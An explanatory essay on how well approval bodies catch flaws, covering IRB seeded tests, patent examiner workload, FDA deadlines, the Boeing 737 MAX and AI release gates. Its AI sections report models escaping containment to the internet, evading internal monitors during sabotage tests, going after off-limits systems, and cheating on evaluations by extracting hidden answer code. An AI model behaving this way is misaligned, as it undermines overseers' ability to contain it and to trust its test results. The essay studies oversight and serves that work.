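The best-known example comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress. For *Human Subjects Research* (2009), GAO staff invented a medical device company and a gel to prevent scar tissue, which surgeons would pour into a patient's abdomen after an operation. The study plan called for more than a litre of it. GAO designed the gel to resemble the Food and Drug Administration's examples of high-risk devices, and falsely claimed that the agency had already cleared it for sale.

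GAO sent the plan to three IRBs. Two refused it because they saw too little evidence that the gel was safe. The third, a commercial board called Coast IRB that charged applicants for its reviews, approved it without checking the claim about clearance. With that approval, a real company could have started recruiting patients.

The failure is more worrying because the flaw was glaring and two other boards noticed it, but we can't estimate Coast's detection rate from a single test. Even if the board normally caught 90 percent of dangerous studies, it would have had a one in ten chance of missing this one.

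We would have learned a lot from a few more tests. If the results are independent, a reviewer with a 50 percent detection rate misses five unsound proposals in a row only 3 percent of the time (0.5⁵), so five straight misses are strong evidence that a reviewer's true detection rate is below 50 percent. A few tests would also let us tell apart the two reviewers in the opening example, which nobody could do from their approval rates. The random one would miss all five unsound proposals 87 percent of the time, and the careful one would do so once in 100,000 times.

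It takes longer to show that a reviewer is very good. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, five catches in a row rule out a detection rate much below 55 percent, but ruling out rates below 90 percent takes 29 in a row.

These calculations assume that the planted flaws are about as hard to spot as real ones, which a tester can't be sure of. Boards may also be good at finding one kind of flaw and bad at another, as Goldman and Katz found with consent forms and study designs. A reviewer who refuses everything would pass every seeded test, so testers need to include some sound proposals too. Reviewers who learn that a test is under way will presumably read more carefully until it is over.

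### Delays and pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

An approval rate is even less informative for an AI release gate than for a court, because a company releases so few models. Suppose reviewers see twelve models a year, each with a 2 percent chance of being unsound. All twelve would be sound in 78 percent of years, and in those years a perfect reviewer would approve every one.

OpenAI and Anthropic don't routinely publish how long their reviewers spend on a model or how many models they send back. But both have announced decisions to hold something back. The table lists the main ones from 2026 and whether each came from a formal gate or from executives acting outside one.

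| When | Company | What it held back | Origin of the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | OpenAI | Its most permissive cybersecurity models, except for vetted organisations | Probably the formal gate, as OpenAI had begun to treat a model as High |
| April | Anthropic | Public release of Claude Mythos Preview | Unclear |
| July | OpenAI | Research runs in which models could execute code or use tools with internet access | Executives, after the Hugging Face break-in |
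| From August 7 | OpenAI | Work on Astra that did not meet new security controls | Formal gate |
| August | OpenAI | Two weeks of reinforcement learning, and its largest planned run until August 28 | Both, and hard to separate |
| August and September | OpenAI | Astra's release, by some weeks, and then general access to its most advanced cybersecurity abilities | Mainly the formal gate |
| September 20 to October 1 | OpenAI | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | Executives, after an agent reached the internet |
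| November to January | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model, for at least six weeks | Executives |
| From November | Anthropic | General release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve | Executives |

Astra is the clearest case of a formal gate having an effect. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, said the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. A model reaches that level in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI paused the work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as a requirement of the Preparedness Framework,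 and Fortune (2026) reported on August 18 that OpenAI had never before paused development over safety.

The rubber-stamp test here is whether OpenAI would have acted the same way if the test results had been better, and apparently it would not have. OpenAI rated its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol High under the same framework, and there is no sign that it paused Sol's development. Astra's results were worse, and OpenAI treated it differently. This is only one comparison, but it is evidence that the findings affected the decision.

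The Hugging Face break-in complicates that comparison because it had happened only weeks earlier. OpenAI's explanations vary. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both the break-in and the Astra results as reasons for slowing down. According to Fortune, the company told reporters the same day that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". On September 1, Fortune (2026) quoted a spokesperson who said Astra was late because "everything was paused after Hugging Face". OpenAI might well have suspended some of this training even if Astra had been a weaker model.

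The pause was also narrower than the halt in development that the framework requires for a Critical model, because some of Astra's training and evaluation met the new security requirements and continued. OpenAI could defend this by saying that it had not yet confirmed the Critical finding. It did not publicly class Astra as Critical until *Path to Astra*, which confirmed the finding and also announced that the model's safeguards were good enough for release.

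OpenAI released Astra on September 3, 27 days after the first warning. Its *Safety overview* (2026) lists the safeguards it had added, including an alignment evaluation that can block a model from internal use. The overview also reports a finding that might have counted against release: Astra was harder to monitor than Sol, and when testers told it to carry out certain kinds of sabotage, it could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors. OpenAI answered that Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions. In one simulation, Sol went after off-limits systems in 56 percent of tests, and Astra never did. That may be a good reason to release Astra, but outsiders can't tell how bad the monitoring result would have had to be to change the decision.

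The September pause came about differently. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), OpenAI explained that its safety case had assumed the model could not reach the live internet. The agent's escape was in effect an accidental seeded test, and it showed that whoever reviewed the safety case had accepted a false assumption. The safety case had also assumed that monitors would detect such an escape, and they did, but only after the agent had got out.

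OpenAI has since tested its containment deliberately, by having its strongest models attack the barriers around its research systems. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October, reports that the models found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet, and ways to communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. To test the people who approve models as well, someone would have to give them a flawed safety case to review.

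Anthropic's restrictions are harder to connect to its formal procedure. Claw Times reported in April that the company withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because the model could find security flaws on its own. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the main decisions, so outsiders may struggle to tell whether the formal review blocked a release or the chief executive decided against it.

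In August, after OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic maintained that its own guardrails prevented the sort of misbehaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By November, Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained that the company had decided to require better alignment and security than it then had, in a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). He added that no incident had prompted the delay.

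Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls Anthropic's recent steps voluntary and unilateral. They include the pause on general releases and a 14-day wait before the company uses each new frontier model for research into more capable ones. In February, Anthropic had given up its unconditional promise to pause, so the delay would be difficult to attribute to a rule.

A six-week delay hurts a company whose American rivals are rarely more than a few months ahead or behind, so it is reasonable evidence that Anthropic's leaders take the risks seriously. It is much weaker evidence that the reviewers at the gate can refuse a release. Stronger evidence would be a case in which they stopped a model that the executives wanted to release, but none of the public accounts of these nine decisions describes one.

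## Workload, deadlines and rare problems

Reviewers who are willing to refuse a proposal still need time to find out what is wrong with it, and many don't have enough. Suppose a committee has five members, each with six hours a week for reading, and a typical file takes ten hours to read. Together they have 30 hours a week, but a file that every member reads takes 50, so the committee can fully review 0.6 files a week, or about one every twelve days.

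If one file arrives each week, the committee falls behind by 0.4 files a week, or about 21 a year. The members can let the queue grow or read less of each file. Their choice depends largely on what happens if they do nothing and how much work it takes to refuse.

### How overload turns into approval

The easiest way for a committee to save time is to have fewer members read each file. If one member reads it and reports to the rest, the same committee can handle three files a week. But the other four members then vote on a summary, and they hear about a flaw only if the reader noticed it and thought it worth mentioning. If files keep arriving faster than three a week, the reader starts to skim or relies on the applicant's own summary.

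A reviewer who refuses a proposal usually has to write down the reasons, which the applicant may dispute, while approval often takes only a signature. After an hour's reading, a reviewer may have a vague doubt, but turning it into a reason for refusal could take the rest of the day. Reviewers who run out of time and have to decide therefore approve more often, rather than just becoming less accurate in both directions.

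Overload instead causes delay when nothing can go ahead without the reviewer's answer and no deadline forces the reviewer to give one. Until 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had no time limit for reviewing new drugs. Its critics complained less about the drugs it rejected than about how long it took to approve the others, according to Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*. A deadline can replace the delay with hasty approval if the office doesn't also get more staff.

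The AI companies' rules differ in the same way. If OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group were overloaded, that wouldn't necessarily delay a release, because leadership can act without the group. At Google DeepMind, overload should delay a model that has reached a critical capability level, at least on paper.

### Patent examiners with less time

The best evidence that lack of time causes approvals comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office. A patent examiner decides, among other things, whether an invention is new and whether it would have been obvious to a skilled person. The examiner has to search earlier patents and publications, compare them with the application and answer the applicant's arguments, and spends an average of nineteen hours per application. Because applications are legally presumed valid, an examiner must grant the patent unless they can set out a reason to refuse it.

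Frakes and Wasserman, in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant*, relied on the fact that the patent office cuts an examiner's allotted hours per application by about 10 to 15 percent with each promotion to a higher pay grade. In artificial intelligence, one of the most complex fields, an examiner at grade GS-7 gets 45.1 hours and an examiner at GS-14 gets 23.4. For compound tools, one of the simplest, the allotment falls from 19.7 hours to 10.2.

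Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical field, so examiners shouldn't receive better applications after a promotion. Frakes and Wasserman could therefore follow the same examiners through promotions and see whether they began to approve more. Their data covered more than 1.1 million applications that about 9,000 examiners finished reviewing between 2002 and 2012.

Grant rates rose with every promotion. The office granted 68 percent of applications overall, and the same examiner's rate was 18.6 percentage points higher at GS-14 than at GS-7. Some of that increase might come from experience, since examiners at higher grades have usually worked there longer. When Frakes and Wasserman accounted separately for years of service, the increase was 10.3 points. Rates rose in all 37 technical fields they checked.

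The higher pay that comes with promotion doesn't seem to explain the rise in grant rates. Examiners also get raises within a grade, without losing any examination time, yet their grant rates tended to fall the longer they stayed in a grade and then jump at the next promotion. By the ninth year at GS-14, an examiner's rate was more than five percentage points below its level on entering the grade. Examiners may gradually get better at finding grounds for refusal in the time they have, until a promotion takes some of that time away.

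Reduced supervision is harder to rule out as an explanation. Partway through GS-13, examiners gain the right to sign some decisions alone, and at GS-14 they can sign all of them, so they might become less careful when nobody is checking. But grant rates also rose at earlier promotions, which don't formally reduce supervision.

Rejections for obviousness fell most as examiners lost hours, which also points to a shortage of time. These rejections take longer than others because an examiner often has to piece together several earlier documents and explain why a skilled person would have combined them. Examiners who had merely grown lazy would have had less reason to cut back on obviousness rejections in particular.

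Hurried examiners might be approving good inventions that they would once have quibbled over, so a higher grant rate doesn't necessarily mean worse decisions. Frakes and Wasserman checked this with about 172,000 US patents whose inventors had also applied in Europe and Japan, where the patent offices have similar standards but spend more on each application. Forty-four percent of these inventions were approved by both foreign offices. Patents granted by examiners at GS-14 were 7 percentage points less likely to pass both than patents granted at GS-7. The extra patents that result from the higher grant rate are a minority of those granted at GS-14, so their approval rate abroad must be well below average to lower the overall rate that much.

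This doesn't prove that the extra patents are invalid. A foreign refusal is a rough guide to what a US examiner with more time would have done, and inventions that people try to protect on three continents aren't typical. Still, the Utah warrant data showed that judges read quickly but not how this affected their decisions. Here the same reviewers approved more applications, and worse ones, when they had less time to review similar applications.

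Frakes and Wasserman estimate that the patent office would issue 40,000 to 45,000 fewer patents a year if every examiner had as many hours per application as a GS-7 examiner. This would require nearly doubling the time GS-14 examiners get.

### Approvals just before a deadline

A deadline puts the most pressure on cases that are running late. When Congress gave the FDA its first deadlines for new drugs in 1992, drug companies agreed to pay fees to fund more reviewers. In return, the agency was supposed to review nine out of ten drugs on time. The deadline was six months for priority drugs, such as those for conditions without a satisfactory treatment, and twelve months for the others. Congress later cut the twelve months to ten. If the agency missed its targets, it could lose tens of millions of dollars in fees.

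Carpenter and colleagues studied 1,034 drugs that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2008 and found that approvals began to cluster just before the new deadlines. If a priority drug was still under review, its chance of approval was about eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, after the deadline had passed, the chance had dropped to about a twelfth of its peak. Before 1992, there was no similar peak at six months.

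Carpenter and colleagues then examined what happened to 337 of the drugs after approval. Those the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of later receiving a new black-box warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label, and 6.9 times the odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons. The researchers suspect that the damage occurs late in the review, when officials should be settling the wording of the label and planning how to manage a drug's risks. If so, the FDA may have been right to approve some of these drugs but set the wrong conditions.

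The FDA has disputed this research since 2008, when Daniel Carpenter and two other colleagues published an earlier study of the same question. Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reported that the agency couldn't replicate the numbers. Douglas Throckmorton, an FDA official, also pointed out that the agency approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. The remaining drugs may therefore be an unusual comparison group, since some were probably approved quickly because they were plainly safe.

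In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli found clear errors in the data of the 2012 study and argued that it had left out obvious factors that could explain the result. When they corrected the data and added those factors, the link between deadlines and safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli is an FDA economist, so the rebuttal came partly from the agency's own staff, but that doesn't make it wrong.

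Approvals do seem to pile up before deadlines, but the link to safety problems is much less certain. Regulators seldom withdraw a drug for safety reasons, so a few misclassified cases could greatly change the estimated odds. The sample also contains only approved drugs, so it can't show whether a deadline turns refusals into approvals. An official short of time can also meet the deadline by rejecting the application, which hands the work back to the company.

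The Minerals Management Service, which then issued offshore drilling permits, had an even shorter legal deadline of 30 days to act on an exploration plan. The presidential commission that investigated the Deepwater Horizon disaster considered this too short for a proper environmental review. The agency approved BP's plans for the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and exempted the exploration plan from detailed environmental review. On April 20, 2010, the well blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon rig, killing eleven people and causing the largest marine oil spill in US history.

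Nobody seems to have read the paperwork closely. BP's plan for responding to a spill in the Gulf discussed protecting walruses, which don't live there. A few days before the blowout, BP asked to set a cement plug much deeper in the well than the rules normally allowed. According to the commission, an official spoke to the company and approved the request in less than 90 minutes.

With more time to read, reviewers would have caught the walruses, and perhaps the plug. But the commission also found that the agency collected money from the industry it regulated, and that its expertise hadn't kept up with deepwater drilling. Its rules didn't require the pressure test that the crew misinterpreted hours before the blowout, so even a careful reviewer would have had no rule to enforce on that point.

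### What research on IRB workload measures

Most research on IRBs measures how much work they do and how quickly they do it, rather than whether busy boards miss more flaws.

According to *The activity of French Research Ethics Committees*, the average committee dealt with 39 new research plans, 39 revisions and 37 amendments a year. Administration took 480 hours and assessment about 453. The assessment time comes to roughly 12 hours of expert work for each new plan and its later changes, not counting meetings. That might be plenty for a simple study but far too little for a complicated drug trial.

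*Health Research Ethics Committees in South Africa 12 years into democracy* reports that committees reviewed an average of 12 plans per meeting, with a range of 4 to 30. A four-hour meeting would allow 20 minutes for each of 12 plans, or 8 minutes for each of 30. Applicants waited an average of five weeks for a response. The six committees with records of their rejections had turned down an average of 4.5 percent of plans. These figures don't show whether a committee that answers quickly is efficient or careless.

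American regulators don't know either. The Department of Health and Human Services oversees about 2,300 IRBs, but one of its agencies aims for only three or four routine inspections a year, according to GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023). The GAO also found that the department's agencies had not assessed whether IRBs were effective, largely because they hadn't decided how to. In a passage quoted by the University of Pennsylvania, the GAO suggested several methods, including mock research plans, which are a form of seeded test. Until someone runs enough of those tests on busy and less busy boards, the patent study remains the better guide to the effects of overload.

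### Why people miss rare flaws

Patent examiners get plenty of practice at finding problems. They rejected some part of an application as obvious in 72 percent of cases. Reviewers who almost never see an unsound proposal have a further difficulty. People miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect.

In 2005, Wolfe and colleagues used a simulated baggage search to show that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Participants missed 7 percent of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did, as *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts. Other researchers have since found the effect in searches for letters, road hazards and skin lesions. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies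 that also found it in trained radiologists and US airport screeners. Real targets can be rarer than those in the laboratory. In North America, screening finds about three or four breast cancers for every 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*.

Some of these misses probably come from habit. After answering "nothing there" many times in a row, people begin to give that answer too soon. Their attention also drifts. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) asked 60 volunteers to search for targets that appeared in either 10 or 50 percent of trials, and attributed most misses of the rare targets to mind wandering. It is also reasonable to be less suspicious when flaws are rare, because a doubtful case is then more likely to be harmless.

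More time doesn't seem to cure the problem. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* summarises seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues later tried, such as making people answer more slowly and having them search in pairs. The only one that raised detection was inserting bursts of trials in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right, and it also caused more false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting test cases into breast screening did no better than having two people check each image. Seeded tests can therefore measure how many flaws reviewers catch, but they may not help reviewers catch more.

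None of these experiments involved a committee. People searching an image decide within seconds, usually alone, whereas a committee may spend days on a file and then discuss it. I would be surprised if committees showed exactly the same fourfold rise in misses, but their members' attention can drift too, especially after years of sound proposals.

Reviewers at an AI release gate have even fewer bad cases to learn from. In the earlier example of a company with twelve models a year, they would see an unsound one about once every four years.

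### How long AI reviewers have

Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) relays an April 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut safety testing time for a new model from months to days. Testers sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. One current tester said this was a time to be more cautious, not less.

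OpenAI's Johannes Heidecke replied that automation had helped the company strike "a good balance", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. OpenAI was updating its models more often without fully retraining them. It wanted automated tests that could keep pace, along with some deeper reviews.

Automated tests can do in hours what used to take people weeks, so a shorter testing period doesn't prove that OpenAI tested less. But somebody still has to judge the results, and more tests produce a longer file. A committee member who has six hours a week for reading can't finish a file that takes ten hours to read within a week, even if the file is complete on the first day.

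In 2026, OpenAI released Astra 27 days after its first warning. That was longer than the few days reported in 2025, but far shorter than GPT-4's six months. The five-member committee in the example could fully review only two files in 27 days. OpenAI had tested Astra before the warning, however, so the 27 days don't cover the whole review.

Releases may also follow one another closely. When OpenAI skips a European risk update because a stronger model is weeks away, its staff don't have to write about a model they are about to replace, but reviewers will soon have to assess the new model.

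### Automated reviewers

Companies can also let software do some of the reviewing. Meta planned to automate up to 90 percent of its risk assessments for new features and other product changes, according to internal documents described in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (Allyn and Bond, 2025). Human reviewers had previously assessed almost all of these changes, and a change could not reach billions of users until they approved it.

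Under the new system, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an "instant decision" from an AI system, which lists the risks and what the team must do about them. The team then confirms that it has met those requirements. People still review some projects, such as those with new kinds of risk, but generally only if the product team asks them to, so the team has a large say in whether a person reviews its proposal.

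Meta told Allyn and Bond that it was automating only "low-risk decisions" and that it audits the decisions its systems make. But the documents showed that it was considering automation in sensitive areas such as AI safety and risks to young people. Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, later complained of "unfortunate mischaracterizations". According to IAPP's *Meta's risk assessment updates look toward holistic approach*, the company says the changes have nothing to do with replacing human reviews.

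Automation addresses some causes of hasty approval. Software can read a whole file in minutes, and it doesn't become less thorough after a thousand sound proposals. It can also draft reasons for a refusal almost as quickly as it can approve, which removes much of the temptation to approve that patent examiners face. If it handles the simple cases, people have more time for the rest.

Whether this catches more flaws depends on how well the software sorts the cases. Suppose hurried reviewers catch 8 of the 20 unsound proposals in a batch of 1,000. If software approved 900 and sent the 100 it rated riskiest to the same reviewers, they would have ten times as long for each and might catch 90 percent of the flaws they saw. If 15 of the unsound proposals were among those 100, the reviewers would stop 13 or 14. Flaws would also appear in 15 percent of their files instead of 2 percent, which should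 weaken the prevalence effect. But if the software passed on only 8 of the unsound proposals, the reviewers would stop about 7, slightly fewer than when they hurried through all 1,000.

An audit like Meta's may not reveal which of these is happening. Even in the better case, 5 unsound proposals remain among the 900 that the software approved. An auditor who checked 100 of the 900 without error would have a 55 percent chance of finding none of the 5.

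The company would learn more from seeded tests. It could run hundreds of proposals with planted flaws through the software in an afternoon, without using reviewers' time or putting anyone on guard. The planted flaws would have to include ones that a product team could leave out of a questionnaire, because the software is least likely to catch those.

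## Reviewers who depend on the applicant for information

Most approval bodies learn about a proposal mainly from the applicant, who usually knows more about it than they do and wants it approved. If a product team leaves a flaw out of its questionnaire, even a reviewer with unlimited time can miss it. Reviewers often approve proposals without finding out more, which is sometimes sensible.

### When it makes sense to approve unread

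*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Real authority tends to go to whoever has the information. The Israeli directors who almost always saw a single option had formal authority, but the managers held much of the real authority.

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a reviewer and an applicant face several possible projects that look alike until somebody investigates. When they investigate, the applicant has probability e of learning what every project is worth, and the reviewer has probability E. Either can raise their probability by working harder, but each further increase takes more effort than the last.

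A reviewer who learns the facts picks her favourite project, worth B to her. If only the applicant learns them, he proposes his own favourite, which is worth αB to her on average, and she approves it. The number α, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how far their interests agree. If neither learns anything, no project goes ahead and she gets nothing. Her expected payoff is therefore

EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E),

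where g(E) is the cost of her effort. She should keep investigating until a little more effort costs as much as it gains her, which happens where (1 − αe)B equals the marginal cost. The left side is the value of knowing the facts, B, minus what she could expect from simply approving, αeB.

Suppose B is 1, e is 0.8 and effort costs E²/2, so the marginal cost is E. If α is 0.9, the best choice of E is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.28. If α is 0.5, it is 0.60. The more trusting reviewer is therefore uninformed 72 percent of the time. Approving everything unread would give her a payoff of 0.72, and the best level of investigation raises that only to 0.76. For the less trusting reviewer, the best level of investigation raises the payoff from 0.40 to 0.58.

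The danger comes when a reviewer keeps trusting an applicant whose interests no longer match hers. In the simplest version of the model, the applicant's favourite project is also the reviewer's with probability α, and is otherwise worth nothing to her. With α at 0.9 and E at 0.28, the applicant gets an unwanted project approved 5.8 percent of the time (0.72 × 0.8 × 0.1). If α drops to 0.5 and the reviewer doesn't notice, E stays at 0.28 and the rate rises to 28.8 percent. If she noticed and raised E to 0.60, it would be 16 percent.

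In this version, an unwanted project merely wastes an opportunity. Suppose it gives the reviewer a payoff of −5 instead. With α at 0.9, approving an applicant's proposal unread is still worth 0.4 on average (0.9 − 0.1 × 5), but with α at 0.5 it is worth −2. If the harm were 10,000 times the benefit, approving unread would make sense only if α exceeded 0.9999. Aghion and Tirole suggest in a footnote that an uninformed reviewer can withhold approval until the applicant provides information that rules out the harmful project. This remedy works only if the reviewer can verify that information, and a safety case is useful to a reviewer under the same condition.

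An applicant doesn't always want a well-informed reviewer, because she might overrule him. In the model, he volunteers information that would make her investigation easier only if her favourite project would give him more than a fraction e of what his own would. If e is 0.8, her project must be worth more than 80 percent as much to him as his own. The applicants the reviewer most needs to check, those whose interests differ most from hers, therefore share the least.

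Closer scrutiny can also discourage the applicant from doing research. His research helps him only when the reviewer is uninformed, because an informed reviewer ignores his proposal and picks her favourite. If she raises E from 0.28 to 0.60, his expected gain from extra research falls by 44 percent (from 0.72 to 0.40 of the benefit), so he may do less of it. The worked example left this effect out because it held e at 0.8.

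Aghion and Tirole contrast this with embezzlement and tax fraud, where everybody knows in advance what counts as wrong and closer monitoring makes people behave better. An AI developer could be in either position. A developer that conceals a bad test result is like the embezzler, and more scrutiny should help. But a developer that stops looking for unknown dangers because outside testers will look for them is closer to the applicant in the model.

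### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new airliner before it can carry passengers, but the law lets the agency authorise a manufacturer's employees to do much of the checking on its behalf. About 1,500 Boeing employees had this role, and an FAA office of a few dozen people oversaw them. According to a timeline that the Transportation Department's inspector general published in June 2020, the FAA initially delegated 28 of the 87 certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing and had delegated 79 by November 2016.

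The FAA had reasons to trust Boeing. Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft far better than the agency's did, and when the FAA certified the MAX in March 2017, major US passenger airlines had gone eight years without a fatal crash. Daniel Elwell, then the agency's acting head, told senators in 2019 that the FAA would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the certification work itself. In the model's terms, investigating was expensive and α looked high.

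On pilot training, though, Boeing's interests differed from the FAA's. Boeing wanted airlines to be able to move their 737 pilots to the MAX without simulator training, and had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each plane if the FAA required it. The MAX's larger engines tended to push its nose up in some manoeuvres, so Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. The House transportation committee's final report, published in September 2020, describes a 2013 meeting at which Boeing staff worried that presenting MCAS as a new function could lead to more certification work and training. They proposed describing it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system.

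Boeing originally designed MCAS to work only at high speed and to move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016 it extended the software to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. A false reading from one sensor could now set it off. In March of that year, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. The inspector general found that the agency's flight-test staff knew about the more powerful version, but key certification engineers and the officials who decided on pilot training told him they did not.

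The House committee also found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about a 2012 simulator session, although some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about it. In that session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds.

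Boeing employees with FAA authority sometimes made the decision themselves. In 2017 Boeing discovered that an alert meant to warn pilots when two sensors disagreed did not work on most MAX aircraft. One of these employees agreed to put off the repair until 2020. The FAA learned of the fault only after a crash.

In October 2018 a false sensor reading set off Boeing's MCAS software on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and in March 2019 the same thing happened on an Ethiopian Airlines flight. The software repeatedly forced the nose down, the pilots lost control, and the two crashes killed 346 people. The inspector general concluded in February 2021 that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The agency could have refused to certify the aircraft, but some key officials were judging an earlier, weaker version of the software.

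People still dispute how much of this was deliberate. Boeing admitted in a January 2021 settlement with the Justice Department that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for training. A jury acquitted one of them, Mark Forkner, of fraud in 2022. His intentions matter for assigning blame, but a training official who relies on an outdated description will make the same mistake whether the sender lied or forgot to update it.

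Better information alone would not have been enough. In December 2018, after the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed the problem. The agency, which had already sent pilots new instructions, let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the Ethiopian crash came three months later.

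In December 2020 Congress required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of software that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command. Congress also limited what the FAA can delegate before checking a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react. A duty to disclose is valuable because FAA officials who had never heard of the 2016 change could not have asked about it.

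### What outside evaluators can see

AI developers depend even less on a regulator than Boeing did. Their staff choose the tests, run them and write the report, and their executives decide whether to approve the model. An outside evaluator can check some of this work if it has enough time, can examine the model closely, and can learn how the company built and tested it.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, sort outside access into three levels.

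| Level | Access to the model | Information from the developer | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Evaluators send requests and read the answers, sometimes with the model's written reasoning | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model with low risk |
| AL2, grey-box | They also see some of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words | Substantial | A release with a large jump in abilities |
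| AL3, white-box | They see all of its internal calculations and can retrain it | Comprehensive | A step change in abilities, or a release decision that depends on the results |

The EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term, and Charnock and colleagues propose these levels to fill the gap. In practice, evaluators have usually had black-box access, often for days rather than weeks. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and the UK's AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

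Developers have legitimate reasons for caution. An evaluator with grey-box access might be able to work out a model's size and design, and an evaluator that works for several companies could carry knowledge from one to another. Charnock and colleagues think developers could manage most of these risks with measures common in other industries, such as temporary accounts and on-site reading rooms.

### What METR could and couldn't publish

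METR has been unusually frank in its notes about the conditions it accepted for its reviews. In October 2025 it described its review of the tests that OpenAI had run before releasing gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download and modify. OpenAI had retrained a version of the model for harmful uses to see whether it could reach the High threshold in biology or cybersecurity. METR reviewed the methods under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve METR's text before publication.

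OpenAI also set the scope of the review. METR could only recommend changes to the tests that OpenAI could carry out in 14 business days, and it did not assess whether OpenAI should release the model. METR made 17 recommendations, which also went to the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI counted nine as adopted, while METR's own tally comes to eight. METR considered six urgent and judged that OpenAI had carried out five of them, so the review evidently improved the tests.

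The remaining urgent request was for clear criteria for classifying a model as High. An earlier OpenAI model, o3, had already beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, so the classification of a new model might have depended on the fourth. OpenAI replied that it made these decisions through a "holistic process", and later that it had internal thresholds for biology, registered in advance, which it did not share. METR could therefore check how OpenAI had run the tests, but not whether the results met OpenAI's own standard for High. At OpenAI's request, METR also removed a passage on this subject that compared the published paper with an earlier draft, because OpenAI considers its drafts confidential.

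OpenAI gave METR more access and information in June 2026, for an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR could use the finished model and a version without the usual guardrails, read the model's raw reasoning, and see OpenAI's answers to a risk questionnaire. This was still black-box access by Charnock and colleagues' definitions, though with more than minimal information.

METR tried to measure Sol's time horizon, meaning how long humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. But the model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours, with an enormous margin of error, if it threw out those attempts. METR considered none of these figures robust, so it relied partly on other test scores from OpenAI,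 the applicant, to conclude that Sol was probably not far beyond other leading models and did not reach the Critical threshold for speeding up AI research.

OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve this text too. METR's understanding with them was that they would check for confidential details, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". We can reasonably believe METR that OpenAI did not use this right here. But readers who see only the reviews that companies allowed evaluators to publish can't tell how often companies have blocked conclusions elsewhere.

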